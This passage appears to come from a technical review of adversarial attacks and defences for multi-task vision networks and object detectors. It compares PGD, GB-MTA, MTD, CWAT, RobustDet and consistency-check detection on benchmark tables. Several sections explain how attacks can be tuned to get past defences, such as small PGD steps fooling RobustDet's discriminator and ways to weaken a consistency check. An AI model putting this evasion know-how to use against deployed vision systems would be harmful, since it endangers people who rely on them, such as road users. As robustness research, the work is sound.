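| Normals | none | 10.82 | n/a | 19.02 | 18.49 |
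| Normals | segmentation | 7.43 | 6.61 | 12.99 | 12.35 |
| Edges | none | 22.57 | n/a | 81.77 | 68.06 |
| Edges | segmentation | 12.93 | 6.44 | 135.4 | 125.8 |

Under PGD, tuning the weights appears to make depth estimation far more robust, reducing the error increase from 5.74 to 1.25. Under Auto-PGD, the tuned network does slightly worse than the untuned one. Another attack, which adjusts the weight of each task's gradient at every step, also removes the advantage. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to an attacker even though damaging perturbations still exist.

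Adding segmentation to edge detection seems to help under PGD, where the increase in edge error drops from 22.57 to 12.93, but under the stronger Auto-PGD attack it rises from 81.77 to 135.4. The measurements are noisy, though. The two Auto-PGD entries for a network trained only on edges differ (81.77 and 68.06), even though it has no task weights to tune.

Ghamizi and colleagues' results don't show that adding tasks generally does harm, either. With equal weights and PGD, the added task improved robustness in 11 of the 20 task pairs. All four auxiliary tasks they tried made prediction of surface normals and edges more robust. For these two tasks, that contradicts their statement that single-task networks were no more vulnerable than multi-task ones under per-pixel budgets. Adding segmentation still helped depth and normals under Auto-PGD.

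The segmentation scores are hard to interpret because the error is 1 minus the IoU and can't exceed 1. A network with a clean IoU of 0.47 has an error of 0.53, which can grow by at most 0.47/0.53, or about 89%. A more accurate network starts with a smaller error, which can grow by a larger percentage, so the network can look more vulnerable on this measure. The small increases in the segmentation scores may therefore partly reflect better clean accuracy.

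Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. For equally weighted tasks, they prove that adding one raises the vulnerability by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\mathbb{E}\|r_{\text{new}}\| + \max_i \mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\right),$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is the new task's input gradient and the maximum is over the existing tasks. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that adding a task with a long gradient does harm. But when they added tasks to the attack one at a time, the vulnerability often rose, mainly when segmentation joined. Mao and colleagues saw something similar with depth, which increased the joint gradient instead of shrinking it. In a detector, the relative size of the classification and localization gradients may therefore matter as much as the angle between them.

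Ghamizi and colleagues recommend choosing auxiliary tasks that are hard to attack. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this work to adversarial training. To improve robustness without collecting more data, the method adds Pareto-optimal auxiliary tasks to a single-task model and regularizes the curvature of the gradients across the tasks. A developer could use it to add a third task to a detector, but it doesn't address a conflict between classification and localization, both of which the detector needs.

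### Attacks that balance the tasks

Gradient size also affects attacks on several tasks at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks that predict segmentation, depth and surface normals on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. An attack on the summed loss damaged the three tasks in much the same pattern as an attack on segmentation alone, which suggests that the segmentation gradient dominated the sum. Their alternative, GB-MTA, divides each gradient by the current value of its loss and follows the signs of

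$$\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}.$$

This is the gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so doubling a loss of 0.1 counts as much as doubling a loss of 2.

With PGD and a budget of 8, GB-MTA worsened the performance of a network with a fully shared backbone by an average of 88.5 percent across the three tasks. Attacking the summed loss worsened it by 58.8 percent, and attacking depth alone worsened it by 105.7 percent. GB-MTA was the strongest attack on most of the networks tested, but it was not the strongest on the fully shared network, the design closest to a detector, in either dataset.

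Dividing by the loss could also work badly for SSD. With smooth L1, the ratio of slope to loss for a small coordinate error $e$ is $2/e$, which grows without limit as the box gets more accurate. With cross-entropy, the ratio for the raw score of the correct class approaches 1 as the probability of that class approaches 1. For $e = 0.1$ and a class probability of 0.9, the two ratios are 20 and about 0.95. Other things being equal, GB-MTA would mostly attack the boxes that already fit well.

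Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on each kind of attack. The table shows the average percentage by which performance worsened under attack, so lower is better.

| Training attack | Segmentation attack | Normals attack | Depth attack | Summed-loss attack | GB-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 53.4 | 105.7 | 58.8 | 88.5 |
| Segmentation | 14.7 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Normals | 20.2 | 10.6 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
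| Depth | 16.6 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Summed loss | 13.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 |
| GB-MTA | 13.6 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

Training on the summed loss beat training on any single task under all five attacks. Zhang and Wang found the opposite on SSD, where combined-loss training did worse than classification-only training. Disagreement between tasks evidently doesn't always make combined-loss training fail. Balancing the gradients during training changed the results by at most 0.4 points (last two rows), even though GB-MTA was much stronger than the summed-loss attack on the undefended network.

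The network trained on normals attacks is the least robust of the five trained networks, even when the test attack targets normals. Similarly, SSD resisted localization attacks better after training on classification attacks. But these percentages are relative to each network's own clean performance, so a network with poor clean performance could look robust. The table also doesn't include max-loss selection, so it doesn't test MTD's approach directly.

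The same experiments measured how much an attack on one task harmed the others. Attacking segmentation harmed the other tasks 0.02 times as much as it harmed segmentation when each task had its own network, but 0.46 times as much when they shared a whole backbone. For attacks on normals, this ratio rose from 0.17 to 0.53. The separate networks had three times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not be the only cause of the increase. Still, the results agree with Zhang and Wang's finding that an attack on either of SSD's losses harms both tasks.

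### Disagreement as a warning

An attack that harms two tasks doesn't necessarily make them wrong in the same way. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use this to detect attacks on driving photographs from the BDD100k dataset. They run an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately, on the same image and check whether the results agree. The two models are separate networks. Two detections match if their boxes have an IoU above a threshold, for example 0.5, and their labels are the same. The consistency score is

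$$C = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}},$$

where $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that the two models report. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six of them match, the score is 0.67. The defence flags an image as attacked if its score falls below a chosen threshold.

For one pair of models, the average scores were as follows, with PGD attacks that take 40 steps and have a budget of 16 in the single-model cases:

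| Images | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both that also rewards agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Attack detection worked best for pairs of models with similar architectures and backbones, even though attacks transferred most between them. An attack on a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone also cut the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models then predicted different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes, which suggests that detection doesn't depend on one model staying accurate. For the best pairs, a randomly chosen clean image had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen attacked image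 99.9 percent of the time.

The last row of the table describes an attacker who knows about the defence and adds a term that rewards similar outputs from the two models. This raises consistency from 0.34 to 0.52 but makes the attack slightly less damaging. Even when the attacker put almost all the weight on agreement, clean images scored higher than attacked ones 95 percent of the time. But the agreement term compares the models' raw proposals before NMS, while the defence compares their final detections. An attack that targeted the final matches more directly might be better at evading the defence.

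*Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes attacks that damage chosen tasks and preserve the rest, the opposite approach to the attack on both models. Such an attack would be hard to notice from the preserved tasks alone, but a consistency check could compare their accurate outputs with the damaged ones if the tasks describe something comparable.

Consistency checks also don't repair the output they flag, so a car still needs another way to find the cyclist. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare their method with RobustDet, which they adapted to Faster R-CNN. RobustDet raised the detector's mAP under attack from 0.18 to 6.2 but lowered its clean mAP from 30.2 to 19.8. They report a "detection rate" of 99.9 percent for their own method and 19 percent for RobustDet, but the first figure is the share of attacked images that their method flags, and the second is the share on which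 RobustDet's output still matches the true objects well enough.

### Why a detector is a special case

In most of these studies, each task has its own score, and the attacker tries to do a lot of damage on average. Depth estimates, for example, can still be useful when the segmentation is wrong. A detector's class and box, however, describe the same object, and mAP scores them jointly.

A detection fails if either its label or its box is wrong, so the attack that causes the most errors on average may not make the most detections fail. Suppose a classification attack leaves 20 percent of labels and 90 percent of boxes correct, while a combined-loss attack leaves 50 percent of each correct. The combined-loss attack leaves fewer outputs correct on average, 50 percent instead of 55. But if label and box errors are independent, 25 percent of detections survive it, while only 18 percent survive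 the classification attack. Misaligned gradients can force an attacker who targets both tasks to compromise between them, but an attacker can make detections fail by targeting only one, so the protection that Mao and colleagues describe is weaker in a detector.

For the same reason, methods that balance an attack across tasks may waste effort. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* shifts weight from tasks that the attack has already fooled to those it hasn't. That makes sense when one image must fool several classifiers, but once a detector mislabels a car, an attacker gains little by also moving the car's box and would do better to attack the next object.

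A detector's two outputs also can't be used to check each other in the way that two complete models can, because an error in either output doesn't contradict the other. For example, a box around a car could be in the wrong place while the label "car" is still correct. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit can usefully compare their models because each one predicts both a location and a class. A developer would need to add a second source of both to use the same defence.

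The experiments with auxiliary tasks compare networks with and without the extra task, but a detector without localization has no mAP to compare. A developer could still test whether localization helps or harms robust classification by adversarially training several SSDs with different weights on the localization loss. Measuring class accuracy on the same default boxes, under the same strong classification attack, would separate this effect from changes in the quality of the predicted boxes.

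## Retesting the schemes with stronger attacks and better pre-training

To compare training schemes fairly, Li and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) used the same detectors, starting weights and test attacks for each one. They found almost no difference between MTD, CWAT and plain combined-loss training. Changing the backbone's starting weights mattered far more, and usually improved robustness to classification and localization attacks together.

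### A finer attack

According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies tested robust detectors only with PGD steps as large as the whole budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and the attack starts from the original image. The first step moves a pixel to +8 or −8, and if the gradient then changes sign, the next step returns it to 0. The pixel can never stop at +3, even if the loss is highest there.

Attacks with a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget did more damage than those with steps of a tenth, a half or all of it. The retest attacks therefore take 20 steps of size 2 and maximize either the classification loss, the localization loss or CWAT's class-weighted sum of the two.

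The retests used the same Pascal VOC training and test sets as the earlier studies. SSD took 300 × 300 pixel images, and Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet-50 backbone, took 1000 × 600 pixel images. Every detector except RobustDet was trained on clean VOC images before adversarial training. For RobustDet, the retests used the weights its developers had released. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

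| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, classification attack | SSD, localization attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, classification attack | Faster R-CNN, localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Combined-loss attacks | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
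| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Under any one attack, combined-loss training, MTD and CWAT score within 1.4 points of each other. Each score comes from a single trained detector, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Even under the attack that uses its own class weights, CWAT beats combined-loss training by only 0.1 points on SSD and trails it by 1.0 on Faster R-CNN. Its original advantage over MTD was mostly in clean accuracy. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* lists CWAT's VOC scores as 51.3 on clean images (4.7 points above Chen and colleagues' re-implementation of MTD), 22.4 under the classification attack (0.3 above) and 36.7 under the localization attack (1.6 above). In the retest, however, CWAT has the lowest clean score of the three schemes on both detectors.

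MTD has the highest clean score and the lowest score under the classification attack on both detectors. Li and colleagues find the same pattern when they repeat the comparison with better starting weights. Slightly weaker training examples would produce this pattern, although some of the margins are only 0.1 points.

### Why MTD's lead disappeared

MTD's lead over combined-loss training on SSD has shrunk with each new comparison:

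| Study | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | +9.3 | +10.8 | +4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, no loss caps | −0.3 | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Li and colleagues | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Both schemes contributed to the change. Between the 2019 study and the retest, the score for combined-loss training rose from 38.7 to 54.8 on clean images and from 27.2 to 37.7 under the localization attack, while MTD's score under the classification attack fell from 29.1 to 19.6.

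Initialization probably explains much of the improvement in combined-loss training. Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from a working detector. Li and colleagues also compared two starting points for Faster R-CNN. Starting from a detector trained on clean VOC images, instead of a backbone trained only to classify clean ImageNet photographs, raised the score on clean images from 44.6 to 58.5. It added 3.3 points under the classification attack and 5.7 under the localization attack. A detector trained on attacked images from the start may never learn the task well, and harder attacks would make this worse.

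The stronger test attack may explain part of MTD's fall. If Zhang and Wang tested with full-sized steps, their score of 29.1 under the classification attack was probably too high. Training length is less likely to explain the change in ranking. The SSDs in the retest were trained for 240 passes through the data, but longer training improved robustness only slightly with an ordinary backbone.

Initialization can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also started from a clean-trained SSD and still found that MTD performed better. They generated training attacks differently for the two schemes, which could account for some of its advantage.

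The retest may also have used a different version of MTD. Zhang and Wang's rule chooses one attack per image, but the formula in the retest takes the larger loss for each object. If the code follows that formula, the MTD rows aren't results for Zhang and Wang's rule.

The difference could be large. For an object whose correct class has a probability of 0.7, the cross-entropy is about 0.36. If each of its four box coordinates is off by 0.2, the smooth L1 loss totals 0.08, so the per-object rule attacks only the class. If most objects are like this, this version of MTD is close to training on classification attacks alone.

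Combined-loss training may not differ much from that either. After this training, SSD scores 20.3 mAP under the class-weighted combined attack and 20.7 under the classification attack. The two attacks would do similar damage if the classification gradient determined most of the pixel changes in the combined attack. The three schemes may therefore score alike partly because they train on similar images.

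To find out, one would have to train another detector on localization attacks alone. Zhang and Wang included single-loss training, but the retest doesn't.

### How small steps get past RobustDet

RobustDet originally scored 41.5 under the classification attack and 45.2 under the localization attack. Li and colleagues retested it using its released code and weights and the same attack budget, changing only the step size. The scores fell to 0.7 and 3.9, slightly below those of an undefended SSD.

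RobustDet's discriminator decides how much of each convolution kernel to use for an image. Li and colleagues found that it works only against large perturbations and that several small updates easily get past it. This may be because of how the work is divided among the kernels.

Suppose a layer has one kernel for clean images and a robust kernel for attacked images, and the discriminator weights them 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean image. A full-sized first attack step changes every pixel by 8. The discriminator detects the noise and shifts the weight to the robust kernel, which was trained on similar images.

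With a first step of only 2, the image still looks clean, so the discriminator leaves most of the weight on the clean kernel. That kernel has had little training against attacks, and even a small perturbation can do damage.

Later steps can keep the weights there, because the attacker's gradient also passes through the discriminator. If a shift towards the robust kernel would lower the loss, the gradient points away from that shift. By the end, many pixels may have changed by the full 8, but the perturbation has developed so as to keep the discriminator wrong.

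RobustDet's training includes a loss meant to make its discriminator harder for an attacker to fool. The detector also remained robust in its original tests with 1, 5, 10 and 20 PGD steps. But if those steps were all full-sized, adding more wouldn't expose the problem.

The failure also affects how to interpret RobustDet's gradient measurements. The model's gradients on clean and attacked images were nearly perpendicular, and training on one kind of image barely changed the loss on the other. But those measurements presumably used attacks that the discriminator detected. When the discriminator misclassifies an attacked image as clean, the model processes it with nearly the same kernels as a clean image, and the separation disappears. RobustDet's results are therefore not evidence that separating clean from adversarial images makes a detector robust.

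### Starting from a robust backbone

The earlier schemes all started with a backbone pre-trained on clean images. Li and colleagues instead use one adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. They then train the whole detector on attacked images with the AdamW optimizer, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone so that it keeps most of what it has learned.

| Training with the new recipe | SSD, clean | SSD, classification attack | SSD, localization attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, classification attack | Faster R-CNN, localization attack |
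|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-loss attacks | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| MTD | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| CWAT | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

With Faster R-CNN, the recipe raises MTD's score from 18.2 to 30.8 under the classification attack and from 39.7 to 51.4 under the localization attack. Under either attack, the gain is more than eight times the largest difference between the schemes on Faster R-CNN. The clean score also rises by 10 points.

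The gains on SSD are smaller and harder to attribute. Li and colleagues describe the robust backbone as a ResNet-50, whereas SSD usually uses a VGG16, so the recipe may have changed the architecture too.

Both scores rise, so the earlier detectors were clearly far from any limit at which a gain under one attack would require a loss under the other. A trade-off could still exist, because better features might improve both tasks and still leave the developer to choose which one to improve a little more.

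To see which parts of the recipe matter, Li and colleagues varied them on Faster R-CNN with combined-loss training:

| Starting weights | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| Detector trained on clean VOC | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
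| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | zero | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, using a robust backbone instead of the clean-trained VOC detector adds 10.0 points under the classification attack and 8.7 under the localization attack. With AdamW at the full rate, the robust backbone loses most of its advantage, apparently because training overwrites it.

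The row with a learning rate of zero is the most informative about a conflict between the two losses, because neither loss changes a frozen backbone, so opposing gradients can't harm it. If such a conflict did serious harm, freezing the backbone should help at least one kind of robustness. But letting both losses adjust it slowly gives about 2 points more under each attack than freezing it. The losses could still conflict in the layers that Faster R-CNN's outputs share after the backbone, since those layers were trained in every version.

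Longer training can't replace robust pre-training. Without it, Faster R-CNN remained well behind the recipe even after ten times as much adversarial training. Doubling the recipe's training schedule raised the clean score by 0.4 points but lowered the scores under both attacks by 1.0 point. Li and colleagues, however, describe this result as modest gains.

Stronger training attacks didn't help either. The recipe uses FreeAT, which gets the weight gradient and the input gradient from the same backward pass and uses each batch four times. It makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training. Full PGD training with ten steps takes about ten times as long, and the resulting detector scored 32.4 under the classification attack and 51.3 under the localization attack, almost the same as with FreeAT.

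FreeAT also gives combined-loss training a practical advantage. Combined-loss training uses the same loss for the attack and the weight update, so one backward pass is enough for both. A scheme that attacks a different loss needs a second pass.

Li and colleagues estimate that adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training. However, developers can download several backbones that have already been trained this way.

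*FROD* (Awais, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a detector can lose this robustness. A RetinaNet with a robust backbone, trained on clean VOC images in the usual way, scored 0.6 under a ten-step classification attack, barely more than the 0.01 of a detector with an ordinary backbone.

They then retrained at most one of the backbone's four blocks and let batch normalization update its averages on the new images. Without adversarial training on detection data, the score rose to 20.2 under the classification attack and 35.8 under the localization attack. With the old averages, the same detector scored only half as high under the classification attack, at 10.2.

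### Backbones and heads

Li and colleagues also compared three detectors with different heads on the same backbone, using the COCO dataset and a budget of 4. The detectors were the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict a set of objects directly. With robust ResNet-50 backbones, all three scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack at an IoU of 0.5.

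Changing the backbone made more difference. ConvNeXt-T has about as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its robust version is more accurate under attack on ImageNet, at 48.8 percent compared with 36.4 percent. Switching to it raised the three detectors' scores by 4.3 to 6.9 points under the classification attack and by 3.6 to 6.4 points under the localization attack.

A better architecture might have caused these gains, so another test compared two robust versions of ConvNeXt-T with different pre-training. The version that was more robust on ImageNet scored higher in all three detectors, by 2.2 to 3.1 points under the classification attack and 1.4 to 3.3 under the localization attack.

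They conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the heads do. Two further experiments support this. Attacks computed on one detector transferred better to a detector with the same backbone and different heads than to one with the same heads and a different backbone. They also split an image classifier into a shallow and a deep half and adversarially trained only one of them. Accuracy under attack was 38.6 percent when they trained the shallow half this way and 9.9 percent when they trained the deep half. They explain that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, so it is easier to suppress early.

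This conclusion fits the classification attack better than the localization attack. At an IoU of 0.75, Faster R-CNN and FCOS score 31.6 and 32.4 on clean images, but 17.0 and 28.0 under the localization attack. They have the same type of backbone, so the rest of the detector affects how accurate its boxes remain under attack.

DN-DETR is also an exception to the rule that both kinds of robustness rise together. A robust backbone raised its score at an IoU of 0.5 from 18.4 to 27.7 under the classification attack, but only from 43.6 to 43.8 under the localization attack.

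### Training on one loss, both or neither

Awais and colleagues provide some of the single-loss evidence that the retest lacks. They finished training their RetinaNet with one-step attacks on the classification loss alone. On VOC, its score rose from 20.2 to 25.2 under the classification attack and from 35.8 to 41.9 under the localization attack. On COCO, the respective gains were 3.2 and 0.7 points.

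The VOC result resembles Zhang and Wang's, in which training on classification attacks also protected SSD against localization attacks. But the VOC training also penalised drift from the backbone's robust features, so the attacks used in training may not account for the whole result.

Some more recent work doesn't separate the losses. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defends detectors against printed patches and clothing designed to hide the wearer. Its training adds strong noise to small patches on some of the objects and faint noise to the whole image, using the gradient of the full detection loss to determine both kinds of noise. With a robust backbone, a Faster R-CNN trained this way scored 60.2 on images of people in one kind of adversarial clothing, compared with 30.5 for a detector that used the 2023 recipe.

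MTD scored only 1.4 in the same test, but it had no robust backbone, so the comparison can't show whether attacking the full loss is better than selecting between two attacks. The YOLO detectors were left out because no robust versions of their backbones were available, so nobody has tested Choi and Tian's objectness training with this kind of pre-training.

Lébé and colleagues improve robustness without using attacks in training. Their LipSSD limits how quickly the features can change. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if

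$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image $x$ and perturbation $\delta$. If $L = 1$, a perturbation of length 3 can't move the output by more than 3. They constrain the layers of the backbone and the classification head, and leave the box head as it is.

On VOC, with 40 PGD steps and a limit of 3 on the perturbation's length, LipSSD scored 16.6 under the classification attack and 33.2 under the localization attack, while an ordinary SSD scored 1.8 and 2.6. The score under the localization attack rose more even though the box head had no constraint, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the shared features. However, clean accuracy fell from 78.7 to 56.6.

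They can adjust this trade-off by changing the classification loss alone. For class scores $f(x)$ and a parameter $\tau$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}(\tau f(x), y),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2. With $\tau = 1$, the network assigns it a probability of 0.88 and has little left to gain. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability is only 0.55, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A larger lead takes a larger perturbation to overturn.

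In a variant with looser constraints, lowering $\tau$ also improved robustness to the localization attack. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the classification loss changed the backbone's features. But more robust class scores alone would also raise mAP under a localization attack, and this could explain any result in which mAP rises under both attacks.

They also trained two SSDs with MTD, one with batch normalization, as in the original, and one without. Under attacks with a length limit of 5, the version without batch normalization scored 16.8 for classification and 33.3 for localization, compared with 7.5 and 24.9 for the version with it. Their clean scores were 64.1 and 46.6, respectively. The two versions may also differ in other training settings, but here too a choice unrelated to the attack scheme changed the scores far more than the schemes did in the retest.

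### The gap between the two attacks

Robust detectors usually score much higher under the localization attack than under the classification attack. In the retest, the gap is 17.0 points for an SSD with combined-loss training and 21.3 points for Faster R-CNN. The new recipe barely changes the gap. Robust localization could explain it, but so could a weak localization attack or mAP's tolerance of imprecise boxes.

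A box that can move sideways by a third of its width at an IoU of 0.5 can move by only about a seventh at 0.75. If the localization attack mostly causes moderate shifts, the gap should shrink at the stricter threshold. Li and colleagues report both thresholds for detectors trained with their recipe on COCO:

| Detector | Clean, IoU 0.5 | Classification attack, 0.5 | Localization attack, 0.5 | Clean, IoU 0.75 | Classification attack, 0.75 | Localization attack, 0.75 |
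|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 31.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 33.4 | 17.1 | 25.0 |

For Faster R-CNN, the gap falls from 15.0 points to 1.9. The localization attack moves many boxes far enough to fail at an IoU threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.5, so the usual score, which uses 0.5, does not reflect most of the damage.

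Tolerance doesn't explain the gap for FCOS. All its scores are lower at 0.75, but its score under the classification attack is 57 percent of its score under the localization attack at both thresholds. DN-DETR lies in between, and the ratio is 63 percent at 0.5 and 68 percent at 0.75.

The localization attack lowers a clean-trained FCOS from 60.9 to 4.8 at an IoU of 0.5, but it lowers the adversarially trained version by only 2.2 points. The adversarially trained model's boxes may be robust, or the attack may fail to find the perturbations that would move them. A well-fitted box gives a weak gradient that easily changes sign, so an attack on the localization loss may have trouble getting started. Starting the localization attack from an image already altered by the classification attack, or maximizing a different measure of box error, would help distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues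 report neither test.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* cites loss changes as evidence of more robust localization, but these are also inconclusive, because a small rise in smooth L1 loss can be enough to ruin a detection. When coordinates are measured relative to the default box, shifting a perfectly placed box sideways by a third of the default box's width adds only $0.33^2/2 \approx 0.05$ to the loss.

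The same paper also compares confidence scores, counting only boxes that score above 0.3. For an SSD trained with MTD, confidence was about 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 under either attack, so the localization attack lowers confidence about as much as the classification attack does for these boxes. The comparison leaves out objects whose scores fell below 0.3, where the classification attack may do most of its damage.

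Scoring detections without regard to class would show how much of the gap comes from wrong labels. Li and colleagues do something similar for the classification attack, using an error-analysis tool for COCO. The tool first stops penalizing badly placed boxes, then confusion between similar classes, then confusion between any classes. The improvement at each stage shows how much that kind of error lowers the score.

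For all three detectors, most of the damage came from missed objects and from background detected as objects, so ignoring class labels would recover little of the lost score. The classification attack is so effective largely because it interferes with the decision about whether an object is present, which a localization attack affects only indirectly. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the localization attack.

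The gap also varies between datasets. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* lists scores of 13.0 under the classification attack and 13.4 under the localization attack for an MTD-trained SSD on COCO, compared with 29.1 and 31.9 on VOC.

On LARD, a set of simulated views of airport runways, the localization attack does more harm than the classification attack. Lébé and colleagues report that, with the perturbation's length limited to 1, LipSSD scored 22.4 under the classification attack and 20.3 under the localization attack. A similarly constrained version of FCOS scored 67.1 and 37.4. LARD images usually contain one very small object, and the only class is runways. A predicted box for a runway 30 pixels wide fails at an IoU threshold of 0.5 after a sideways shift of just over 10 pixels, while a box for a car 300 pixels wide can shift by 100.
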